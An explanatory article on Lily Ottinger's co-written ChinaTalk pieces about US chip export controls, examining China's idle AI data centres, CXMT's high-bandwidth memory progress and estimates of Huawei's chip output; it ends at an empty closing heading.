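# Lily Ottinger on US semiconductor export controls and Chinese chipmaking

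## Who is Lily Ottinger, and what has she published on chip controls?

Lily Ottinger writes and edits for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. She is credited on several of its 2025 articles about US export controls. These rules require companies to get a licence, which Washington often refuses, before they can sell advanced chips or the machines that make them to China. US officials hope the controls will slow China's progress in artificial intelligence and in the military technology that uses it. People have argued since October 2022, when the first controls appeared, about whether they work.

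Jordan Schneider publishes ChinaTalk and hosts its podcast. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, introduces him as ChinaTalk's founder and editor-in-chief. In *What is ChinaTalk?*, Schneider tells potential advertisers that senior White House officials and congressional staff read him, and he quotes an endorsement ("I like it") from Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the Biden administration wrote the controls. This is a sales pitch and deserves some skepticism, but the newsletter had passed 75,000 subscribers by the middle of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026*.

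Ottinger recounts in *Goodbye, Taiwan* (2026) that she moved to Taiwan with a new mathematics degree and three semesters of Mandarin to teach policy debate at a cram school. She found the ChinaTalk job while living there and left Taiwan in March 2026, after three and a half years. Her work for ChinaTalk goes beyond chips. She and Caleb Harding reported on the American shortage of electrical transformers in a piece that ChinaTalk listed among its best of early 2025, and that April she represented the newsletter at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Nothing in her account suggests training in chip engineering, and the technical claims in the chip articles mostly come from other people.

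### The articles

Most of her chip bylines date from the first four months of 2025, when Washington was changing the rules quickly. According to ChinaTalk's index, she shared four of them with Schneider alone: *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* (6 January), *EMERGENCY EDITION: AI Diffusion Export Controls* (15 January), *MORE Export Controls: Foundry, DRAM, and Reflections on Biden* (16 January), and *Trump's Semis Trade Policy* (22 April). She shared the byline on *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* (4 February) with Schneider and Nicholas Welch, another ChinaTalk editor. She wrote *Mapping China's HBM Advances* (17 April) with Ray Wang, an analyst in Washington who follows the Asian chip industry.

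*Smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, an interview that ChinaTalk (2025) released as a podcast on 22 August, covers the same subject as these, but Ottinger's part in it is less certain. The speakers are Schneider and Steve Burke, who runs the hardware-review channel Gamers Nexus, and nothing in the transcript shows that she worked on it.

No chip article under Ottinger's name alone has turned up, nor has a joint one from after August 2025. The index lists no author for *Ban the H20* (7 March), a piece from the same months, so it can't be attributed to her. This is only weak evidence that no other articles exist, given how much ChinaTalk publishes, but it means that anyone looking for Ottinger's opinion of the controls has to rely on work she co-wrote.

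### What a shared byline can show

How much of Ottinger's own analysis appears in an article depends on the type of article. *China's Weird Chip Surplus* is a digest of two long Chinese articles from November 2024, one by Wu Junyu in the business magazine Caijing and one by Zhang Shuai for the technology site TMTPost. It uses them to examine why China had idle data centres while its AI companies complained of too little computing power. The numbers and most of the explanations come from the two reporters and the industry people they interviewed.

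The ChinaTalk authors chose what to translate and how to frame it, and they occasionally comment. They repeat TMTPost's account of what had become of 188 officially approved Chinese AI models, but add an editor's note that the original gives no source for the figures. They also predict that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had just startled the American industry, would soon ally with one of the big technology firms. Such comments are the closest the chip coverage comes to Ottinger's own judgement, though she is one of three people writing as "we".

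The HBM article carries both Wang's and Ottinger's names, but it is written in Wang's voice throughout. It opens with his biography, relies on "my calculation in early March" from his own checks with suppliers, offers "my best guess" about the Chinese lag, and closes with his thanks to outside readers. Ottinger presumably edited it. Her name is evidence that she thought the analysis was worth publishing, but it doesn't show that she would have made the same forecasts.

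The interviews make it even clearer that editing a piece does not mean agreeing with it, because the speakers disagree with each other. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Schneider talks to Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. Heim wants AI companies to guard their trained models far more closely, since a thief who copies one needs far fewer chips. Schneider doubts that any organisation can keep its secrets from China indefinitely, and worries that classified research would drive away foreign talent.

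Whoever prepares a transcript chooses the cuts, the headings and the summary at the top, and these choices can favor one side. The summary of that January interview introduces a discussion of "regulatory oversights that have allowed China to narrow the gap", which presents Heim's interpretation of events as fact. But readers cannot tell whether Ottinger or Schneider wrote the line.

Some of the interviews were also recorded quickly. Schneider opened an October 2023 episode, *New Export Controls!*, posted under the name Pagoda Capital News, by calling it irresponsible to record so soon and the guests' views "very much half-baked". The January 2025 emergency edition appeared two days after the rule it discussed. According to Lawfare's listing for *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the podcast version featured Heim, Miller, Jimmy Goodrich and Dylan Patel, so its first impressions are theirs.

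### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

Everyone in these pieces is arguing about computing power. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers need them for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. In the January interview, Heim estimated that training a then-current system took around 20,000 chips and thought future systems might need millions.

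Inference had also come to need more computing power. The newer "reasoning" models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so a reply that once took a second might take ten, during which nobody else can use those processors. According to Heim, a chip shortage then reinforces itself, because a company with too few chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, so it earns less and has less to spend on chips for the next model. In the same conversation, Miller pointed out that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with Heim's account.

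Making an AI chip takes more than one company. Nvidia, based in California, designs its processors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC is a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs, and Miller cites its public statement that it produces 99% of the world's AI accelerators. SMIC is the most advanced Chinese foundry and manufactures for Huawei. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. Heim gives the example of a country stuck at 7 nanometres while TSMC works at 3, whose chips would be four to six times worse rather than 10% worse.

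After TSMC makes the chips, much of the work moves to China. Burke told ChinaTalk that Chinese firms make the circuit boards and cooling systems and assemble many of the finished graphics cards, including models that China is not allowed to buy.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) explains the remedy, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack up to sixteen thin slices of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and connect them with tiny vertical wires. A base layer carries signals in and out of the stack, which sits beside the processor. The three leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. China's main contender is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker.

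Foundries and memory makers depend on tools that print circuits onto silicon, etch them, deposit new layers and inspect the result. The lithography machines that do the printing are the hardest to replace. The Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and which China is not allowed to buy. Chinese factories have many of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Exposing and etching the same layer several times with these machines produces finer patterns than a single pass, but it adds steps and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. SMIC made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei this way, but Zakaria writes that without EUV it has struggled to make more advanced chips at a tolerable yield.

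### The rules, October 2022 to January 2025

The controls target nearly every link in this chain, but the US introduced them in stages. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued a rule to restrict both China's purchases of advanced chips and its capacity to make its own, according to a contemporary note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. A few weeks earlier, Sullivan had said that the country must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats that statement as the mandate for the whole policy.

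The part about buying chips had a loophole, because it restricted a processor only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia slowed down the data exchange and sold China the H800, which in Heim's view was just as effective as the chip it replaced. He thinks the United States lost a year to this mistake, and that DeepSeek may have obtained some of its H800s in that time.

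Officials closed this gap in October 2023. Jaramillo, in *The latest U.S. chip export controls*, reported that the revision also aligned American policy with restrictions that the Netherlands and Japan had announced over the previous year, which mattered because both countries make tools that China needs. The new limits were still based on calculating speed. Burke complains that the formula multiplies a figure from the sales brochure by the bit length of the operation and leaves out memory.

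Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, illustrates his complaint. By Wang's figures, it has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance but more and faster memory, which made it attractive for inference. Nvidia could legally sell it there until April 2025.

The US extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024. Until then Huawei could fit its Ascend chips with imported South Korean HBM, and China had no good substitute. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the new package restricted HBM sales to all of China and also covered equipment for producing HBM and DRAM, so that Chinese firms could not simply make their own. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) counted 24 types of tool and three types of software with new or revised controls. Heim told ChinaTalk that inference depends on memory more than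 training does, so the ban probably hurts running AI models more than building them. He did not find this reasoning in the official documents.

The December package also added 140 companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). It expanded the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. CXMT was not added to the Entity List, and Wang noted that it was still not listed in April 2025.

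Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* casts doubt on what two years of these controls had achieved. Chinese firms had used the time between rules to stockpile foreign equipment, and the pressure had sped up Huawei and SMIC's efforts to do without it. This is a drawback of tightening in stages, since each round gives firms notice of the next.

The AI diffusion rule of 13 January 2025 dealt with Chinese companies' access to AI chips outside China. Heim had told ChinaTalk that engineers can use an AI chip from anywhere, whereas a weapon is controlled by whoever holds it. A Chinese company could rent computing power in a third country, or build a data centre there through a shell company. The rule therefore sorted the world into three tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps on chip purchases for most countries, and continued exclusion for China and other adversaries. It also covered the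 weights of certain advanced models, which are the numbers that training produces.

In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Gregory Allen called the framework the Biden administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since October 2022. The Trump administration rescinded it after four months, in May 2025, according to The Fab's *The Trump II Theater*, so the emergency edition of 15 January is now mainly of historical interest.

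*MORE Export Controls* concerns a lesser-known measure from the same week. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, had found that TSMC had probably manufactured the processor in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Heim saw two violations, because Huawei was on the Entity List and the chip exceeded the performance limit. He thought TSMC should have noticed, because the piece of silicon measured about 600 square millimetres, far too big for a phone, and a foundry works closely with its customer on a design.

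Under the foundry due diligence rule, a manufacturer now has to assume that an order for an advanced processor is for a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging firm vouches for it. The rule also tightened the definition of advanced DRAM, which determines which Chinese memory factories can buy American tools. In June 2026, Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official, discussed a "foundry gap still left open" on ChinaTalk's podcast.

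## Why did China have idle AI chips while it was short of computing power?

By September 2024, some data centres in China had stood idle for months and Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent there than in the United States, even though DeepSeek's chief executive repeatedly said he did not have enough computing power. If US export controls were making AI chips scarce, one would expect Chinese companies to use every chip they had and pay high prices for more.

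In *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, Welch, Ottinger and Schneider draw two explanations from the Caijing and TMTPost articles. The first is that many buyers had put their chips where nobody could use them well. The second is that demand for training had dropped before demand for inference was big enough to replace it.

### How many chips did China add in 2024?

Wu Junyu, writing for Caijing, used capital expenditure as a proxy for chip purchases, since tech companies usually spend it on chips and land. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 50.44 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, more than double the year before, and on that trend would pass 130 billion for the full year. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to invest another 84.5 billion. Local governments and state firms had issued at least 30 tenders by mid-October, worth at least 27.5 billion. These figures exclude ByteDance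 and Huawei, which are unlisted and don't publish theirs.

Wu used two other figures to convert yuan into a number of chips. Nvidia reported $6.16 billion of Chinese revenue for the first half of the year, and China Mobile had tendered for more than 9,200 Huawei Ascend servers, which usually hold four to eight chips each. Wu cautiously estimated that China had added 700,000 Nvidia H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips in 2024. ChinaTalk does not show his last step, and the estimate depends heavily on the price he assumed. Doubling Nvidia's half-year revenue gives about $12.3 billion, which would buy 700,000 H20s at $17,600 each or a million at $12,300.

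SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had a higher estimate, which Wu says most Chinese industry insiders did not believe. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, later gave figures for the same year. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also gave figures for that year, citing the market research firm IDC.

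| Source | Foreign chips | Chinese chips | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, for Caijing | 700,000 | 300,000 | H20s and Huawei chips added |
| SemiAnalysis | over 1 million | 550,000 | H20s and all Chinese chips added |
| Blablová and Rahman | about 1 million | 200,000 | Nvidia chips legally delivered; Ascend 910Bs made |
| IDC, via CAICT | about 1.9 million (by subtraction) | over 820,000 | The whole market for AI accelerator cards |

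The sceptical insiders were probably wrong about Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 attempt to count every chip, estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s between the chip's launch and April 2025. If Wu was right about 2024, they must have bought the other 800,000 in the few months just before and after that year. The question is harder to settle for Chinese chips, because the lowest figure covers one Huawei model and the highest covers every Chinese designer.

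ChinaTalk writes that a million new chips would in theory be enough for several clusters of 100,000, the size it thought China would need to compete with the next Western models. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Google alone ran more than a million chips, but warns against comparing the two figures, because China's covers only the chips it added in one year while Google's covers all the chips the company owned.

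The counts also use different units. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) measured Google's holdings in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of calculation. By the conversion rates in ChinaTalk's 2026 count, an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H100 and an Ascend 910B about 0.34. At those rates, Wu's million chips are equivalent to roughly 205,000 H100s, and a cluster of 100,000 H20s to 15,000. Talk of several 100,000-chip clusters therefore made China look much better equipped for training than it was. The conversion understates the H20's value for inference, however, because it ignores the chip's memory.

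Comparing totals is fairer. In the same 2026 count, China's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rent more than a third of that computing power abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google alone at around 5 million.

### Chips in the wrong places

Raw counts also don't show how owners arrange their chips. An Lin, who directs a research centre at Alibaba Cloud, sorted China's "10,000-chip clusters" into fake, pseudo and true ones. The arrangement matters because the chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly.

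Suppose that three companies each own 10,000 H100s and want to train a model like Meta's Llama 3, which by CAICT's account took about 16,000 H100s 54 days. The first company has spread its chips over ten cities, a thousand in each. This is a fake cluster, and since any one site has to do the job alone, it would need 864 days. The second has all its chips in one building but has given half of them to another model, which makes it a pseudo cluster. It would need 173 days. The third can run all 10,000 as a single machine and would finish in 86. (Real clusters are slower, because the work never divides perfectly.)

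An's categories describe what an owner can train, not how much hardware is idle, since a pseudo cluster may be fully in use. Distance between sites is not a permanent obstacle to training. CAICT reports that China Unicom ran a training trial across 300 kilometres and kept over 95% of single-site efficiency.

But many owners in 2023 and 2024 could not have attempted anything like that. Companies and local governments had bought chips assuming that owning them would bring in money, and often had nobody who knew how to network them, schedule jobs or deal with hardware failures. One technical expert told TMTPost that speculators who bought chips "stuffed them into a random data center".

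According to Zhang Shuai's TMTPost article, Chinese AI data centres offered 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024, and customers used 560 million of them, a utilisation rate of 32%. A card-hour is one chip available for one hour, so this is equivalent to about 390,000 chips being available day and night, with fewer than 130,000 in use.

The 32% is less bad than it sounds, because the article treats 40% to 60% as reasonable even for a public cloud and says that privately held computing power generally reaches no more than 5%. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud had been urging the government to move more computing onto cloud services, from which they would profit, so figures that make the cloud look good should be treated a little warily. The following spring, AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) relayed a claim from Chinese news outlets, via MIT Technology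 Review, that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. That figure is an upper limit for new capacity only, so it can't replace the 32%.

Beijing responded by making new data centres harder to build. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, stopped approving energy quotas for them. It might make exceptions for projects that used Huawei chips in one of the eight hubs of "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme to move computing inland, where power is cheap. Some local governments also began to demand results from contractors. Dezhou, in Shandong, wanted the winner of a 200-million-yuan project to run the centre for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from it.

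ChinaTalk expected these measures, together with consolidation in the industry, to make a repeat of the chaos less likely in 2025. This was too hopeful, because a lot of construction was already under way. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, a later ChinaTalk article by Irene and Nick, cites a state newspaper's count of nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation by late 2024 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. The newspaper described one centre, more than 20 kilometres outside a western city, that had filled less than half its racks and used under 30% of its installed capacity. In May 2026, The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* still put utilisation at some western centres at 20% to 30%, against an official minimum of 60%.

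Some local centres were well used. CAICT reports that usage at one in Ningbo has been above 80% since it opened in January 2023, and that another in the small city of Lichuan filled 80% of its capacity within three months. But CAICT chose these centres as models for others to copy, and it concedes that those run by local governments and state firms often do much worse.

### Training demand fell first

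The second explanation is panic buying in 2023. Dozens of Chinese companies were trying to build their own large models, and they wanted chips before the US tightened its export controls again. A planner at one leading tech company said it had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices and bought up scattered stock from small distributors. So the controls helped create the later surplus, because the fear of losing access made companies buy more chips than they needed at the time.

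By 2024 many of them had given up. Of the 188 officially approved models in TMTPost's unsourced tally, only about 10% were still in training, over 30% had made no further progress, and nearly half of the developers had turned to applications. The big companies had also slowed down. According to Wu, this was because their best models were now close to OpenAI's GPT-4, which did not yet have a successor for them to catch up with.

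Inference was growing fast, but from a low base. Baidu's models processed 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in May 2024 and a trillion a day in August. ByteDance reported a tenfold rise.

Many of the old data centres were also unsuited to the new demand. Chatbot users want quick answers, which favours data centres near big cities. Remote sites built for training could not attract inference customers, according to TechSpot's summary of the MIT Technology Review investigation. By early 2025, the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had dropped to 75,000 yuan from a peak of around 180,000, and some owners left their machines idle rather than run them at a loss.

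### Were Huawei's chips more likely to sit idle?

Wu found that idleness was worst at state telecom operators and local governments, and he partly blamed Chinese chips, which he called usable but not yet "good to use". Some of the people Zhang quotes expected Chinese data centres to need three to five years to stop depending on foreign software, and complained that Huawei had built big clusters before customers were ready for them. Others replied that US restrictions would only get worse, so China had to develop its own chips quickly and could accept some waste.

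Software is the main problem. Developers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of programming tools that most AI software already supports. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out twelve years later, and Blablová and Rahman report complaints of bugs, frequent crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has had to send engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help convert their code. Many Chinese teams therefore use Ascend chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. If they were already doing this in 2024, Huawei's chips depended on demand for inference, which had not yet arrived.

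Zhang quotes an expert who was optimistic about the software. CUDA's strength was that it supported many different kinds of AI models, but developers now mostly use similar large models, so a rival has fewer kinds to support. CAICT's examples give this some support. China Telecom trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of Chinese chips, and its Guangdong branch got 2.5 to 4.3 times more output per chip from Ascend hardware by tuning it for DeepSeek's largest model. An ordinary customer who couldn't do that tuning would have missed out on that extra output.

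Neither side gives usage rates for each brand of chip. Even with those rates, it would be hard to tell whether the chips or their owners were responsible for the idle capacity, because Huawei's chips went disproportionately to the state operators that Wu considered worst at keeping their clusters busy. By some accounts, 85% of what China Mobile built in 2024 ran on Chinese chips. Without usage rates I can only guess how much the chips were to blame, but the complaints about their software are too consistent to dismiss.

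### Did the surplus end in mid-2025?

Technical experts at Chinese tech companies told Wu that the gap between training and inference demand might last until the middle of 2025. They were about right on demand, since DeepSeek's success early that year set off a rush for H20s, which Chinese companies had once neglected. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* mentions a Tencent order for 100,000 to 200,000 of them. Washington then halted H20 sales in April. By July, Bernstein's *China AI* (2025) described strong demand and forecast that both foreign and Chinese suppliers would fall short of it for the rest of the year.

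But the idle data centres did not fill up. In July 2026, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) described a shortage of advanced computing power while weaker capacity stood underused, partly because of incompatible software. Four months later, Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quoted Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai data-centre executive, who told a conference that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time". An executive from Tencent's financial cloud business said at the same conference that demand was growing three times faster than supply.

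Judging by rents, the market seems to have tightened later than the experts expected. According to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), an H100 server in the Beijing region cost 65,000 yuan a month to rent in June 2026 and 96,000 in November. The June rent was below the 75,000 yuan charged in early 2025, which would mean that H100s were still getting cheaper a year after the surplus was expected to end. The comparison is rough, since the finance portal doesn't say how many chips its server holds and takes its outlook from unnamed research notes that are very positive about leasing companies.

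Poor deployment now looks like a more important explanation than timing. Rising demand absorbed the good spare chips, but much of the badly built capacity was still idle in 2026. If timing had been the whole problem, demand would have absorbed that capacity too.

### Idle chips as evidence about the controls

China could have idle chips and still be short of computing power because a lab that wants to train a large model needs thousands of good chips in one place, with software that works. A few hundred H20s in a half-empty building in the west are of very little use to it. Idle chips therefore don't show that the controls do nothing. Huang (2026), in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*, reports an analysis in which restricted access to high-end chips is the most critical cost burden for Chinese AI data centres. The low rents of 2024 are also weak evidence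 against a shortage, because they came during a slump in training demand and, according to ChinaTalk, some small cloud companies may have charged little because their service was bad.

Idle chips show that China caused part of the shortage itself. Raising utilisation from 32% to 48% would have given customers as much extra computing as 50% more chips at the old rate, without smuggling or new factories. Better management could have achieved this at most, since chips scattered over dozens of sites are hard to combine. Still, anyone who estimates the effect of the controls from chip counts alone will blame Washington for the loss of some computing power that local officials wasted.

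Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) agree in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that export restrictions limit the supply of chips and that data centre vacancy is high, but they find that companies are still building and filling AI data centres remarkably fast. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

Some of the empty centres may yet find a use. A commentary in Sixth Tone compares them to the fibre-optic cable that telecom companies laid during the dot-com bubble, which became valuable years later. It cites a new data centre in Zhengzhou as an early sign of this. The centre was giving local tech firms free vouchers for computing time, but according to TechSpot, it still struggled to find users.

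## How far can Chinese chipmakers get under the controls?

Chinese companies now make AI processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but their processors are weak and they make too little HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that Chinese factories will supply enough HBM for only 240,000 of them.

### Wang's forecast for CXMT

In *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, on which he shares a byline with Ottinger, Wang estimated in April 2025 that CXMT was three to four years behind the leading HBM makers. In December 2024 he had put the gap at six to eight years.

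The older estimate was based on what CXMT had already made. It had reportedly begun mass-producing HBM2 in the second half of 2024, when the leaders were already selling HBM3E, three generations ahead. The newer estimate relied on CXMT's reported plans. If it mass-produced HBM3 in 2026, as it reportedly intended, it would be about four years behind. If HBM3E followed in 2027, as the Seoul broker Hyundai Motor Securities expected, the gap would be three years. Most of the improvement therefore depended on products that CXMT had yet to mass-produce when Wang wrote. CXMT also planned to skip a generation, HBM2E, because most Chinese AI chips already had that memory, leaving few potential customers.

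Wang's forecast was more cautious than his subtitle, "CXMT Now Just 3-4 Years Behind". He expected HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but thought it was too early to make a prediction about HBM3E.

Wang's technical case started from CXMT's ordinary DRAM. TechInsights had confirmed that CXMT could make modern computer memory at the 1z node, roughly 16 nanometres, which is good enough for HBM3. HBM3E needs the next nodes, 1α and 1β. Memory makers normally want EUV machines for circuits this fine, but Micron introduced its 1α memory in 2021 without them, and Wang thought CXMT might be able to do the same.

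He also saw many risks for CXMT. It had stockpiled enough foreign tools to last until 2026 or 2027, but the American engineers who maintained them had orders to leave. Without EUV, it might end up with the same low yields as SMIC. Washington could add CXMT to the Entity List at any time, and foreign customers would probably avoid it even if its products became competitive. Meanwhile, SK Hynix was about to launch HBM4.

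Later in 2025, Zakaria tried to work out how far a chipmaker could get without EUV. Micron used DUV machines through its 1β node, then used EUV for one layer at the next node, 1γ. He concluded that CXMT could probably reach 1β and make the DRAM for HBM4, but would struggle with HBM4E.

China also lacks the advanced processor nodes used to make the base layers under SK Hynix's and Samsung's best HBM4 stacks. CXMT could make its own base layers on a memory node, as Micron did, but Zakaria estimates that this would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. He is less worried about etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC already sell usable machines. This part of his argument relies partly on advertised specifications, which he admits may be exaggerated.

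### What CXMT had achieved by late 2026

CXMT missed Wang's date for HBM3. In June, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) reported in SemiAnalysis's *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT was still struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-layer HBM3. They assumed that 35% of its memory chips worked before stacking and that 70% of the stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3.

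It seems to have done so. In August, *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (The Information) reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E. In October, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. A month later, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

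Wang was therefore too optimistic about HBM3 and, on paper, slightly too pessimistic about HBM3E. But CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, and reaching that level at the end of 2026 leaves the company about four years behind by Wang's reckoning. It is even further behind in volume. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start nearly three times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one it can sell.

The original article left out stacking and bonding because Wang expected them to be easier for Chinese firms. A year later, Wang and colleagues called stacking the major obstacle. That doesn't quite fit their yield assumptions, in which CXMT loses 65% of its chips before stacking and 30% of its stacks afterwards.

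CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. Ordinary DRAM currently earns it more money and yields over three times as much memory from each wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers print chips. DRAM prices were so high in early 2026 that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70%. The prospectus for its share sale does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect it to use 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because they assume the government will push it to make more.

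### How Huawei got round the memory shortage

Huawei has relied on stocks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Washington announced the HBM ban in December 2024 and gave companies about four weeks to comply. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that time. Including earlier purchases and shipments from other suppliers, China got 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each.

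They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million, mainly because the company designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. Half of these are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower and cheaper memory that CXMT makes in large quantities. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The rest are 950DTs, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

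Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei sells it for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt. That stage requires a lot of calculation but less memory traffic than writing the answer. The HBM ban has therefore reduced the quality of Huawei's chips more clearly than their number so far. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

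### McGuire's comparison with Nvidia

ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Schneider's autumn 2025 interview with former Biden official Chris McGuire, compares Huawei's processors with Nvidia's. The transcript doesn't mention Ottinger.

McGuire calculates total computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. He assumes that customers can link any number of weak chips without losing performance, which favours Huawei. Huawei's chips lag because SMIC remains at about 7 nanometres, while Nvidia's get denser with each new TSMC node. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025, and McGuire calculated from the two companies' published plans that it would be 26 times as powerful in late 2027.

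McGuire then estimated how many chips Huawei would need to match Nvidia's total output in 2027. Nvidia was making 4 to 5 million chips a year, and 25% annual growth for two years would bring that to 7 or 8 million. Multiplying by 26 gives about 200 million Huawei chips. This treats every chip as the company's best model, which he says is probably not accurate.

To work out how many wafers the chips require, he assumes that 30% of the processors work, 75% of those survive packaging, and 50% of China's 7-nanometre production goes to AI chips rather than phones and other products. He concludes that Huawei would need 11 million wafers, compared with TSMC's entire output of 17 million a year.

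McGuire doesn't say how many processors fit on a wafer, but it is possible to check his result. The silicon dies in the 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80. After both kinds of loss, 18 are left. Dividing 200 million by 18 gives 11 million, which means that his figure almost certainly leaves out the 50% allocation. Huawei alone would need 11 million wafers, and China would have to produce 22 million to leave half for everything else. (A 910C actually contains two of these dies, which would double both figures.)

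His harsher case has a similar problem. He says that with a 10% manufacturing yield and a 50% packaging yield, China would need to build an entire TSMC. But these yields raise the number of wafers needed by a factor of 4.5, to about 50 million, which would take three TSMCs. If only a quarter of production went to AI chips, as he also assumes, the total would be about 200 million wafers.

Some of McGuire's inputs are now out of date. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) cites McGuire's later article, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, for a gap of 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI expects 17.5. Huawei has also changed the size of its dies. The last column below uses Epoch AI's figures but keeps McGuire's Nvidia forecast and his more generous yields.

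| | McGuire, generous | McGuire, harsh | With 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips needed | 200 million | 200 million | 131 million |
| Silicon per chip | one 665 mm² die | one 665 mm² die | two 400 mm² dies |
| Manufacturing yield | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Packaging yield | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Wafers for AI chips | 11 million | 50 million | 8 million |
| Share of production for AI chips | 50% | 25% | 50% |
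| Total wafers | 22 million | 200 million | 16 million |

McGuire's conclusion holds in every column. Patel and colleagues conservatively expect SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2027, or just under a million a year. Even on the 2026 figures, Huawei would need more than eight times that capacity.

But Nvidia is a very demanding benchmark. Schneider pointed out that it supplies the whole world, while Huawei mostly needs to supply China. McGuire conceded that if China put all its efforts into one AI company, that company might become a real competitor in the Chinese market. At the generous yields he assumed, half of SMIC's expected 2027 capacity would make nearly 8 million chips of the new size, but China would run out of HBM for them long before it ran out of wafers.

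### Huawei's chips in 2026

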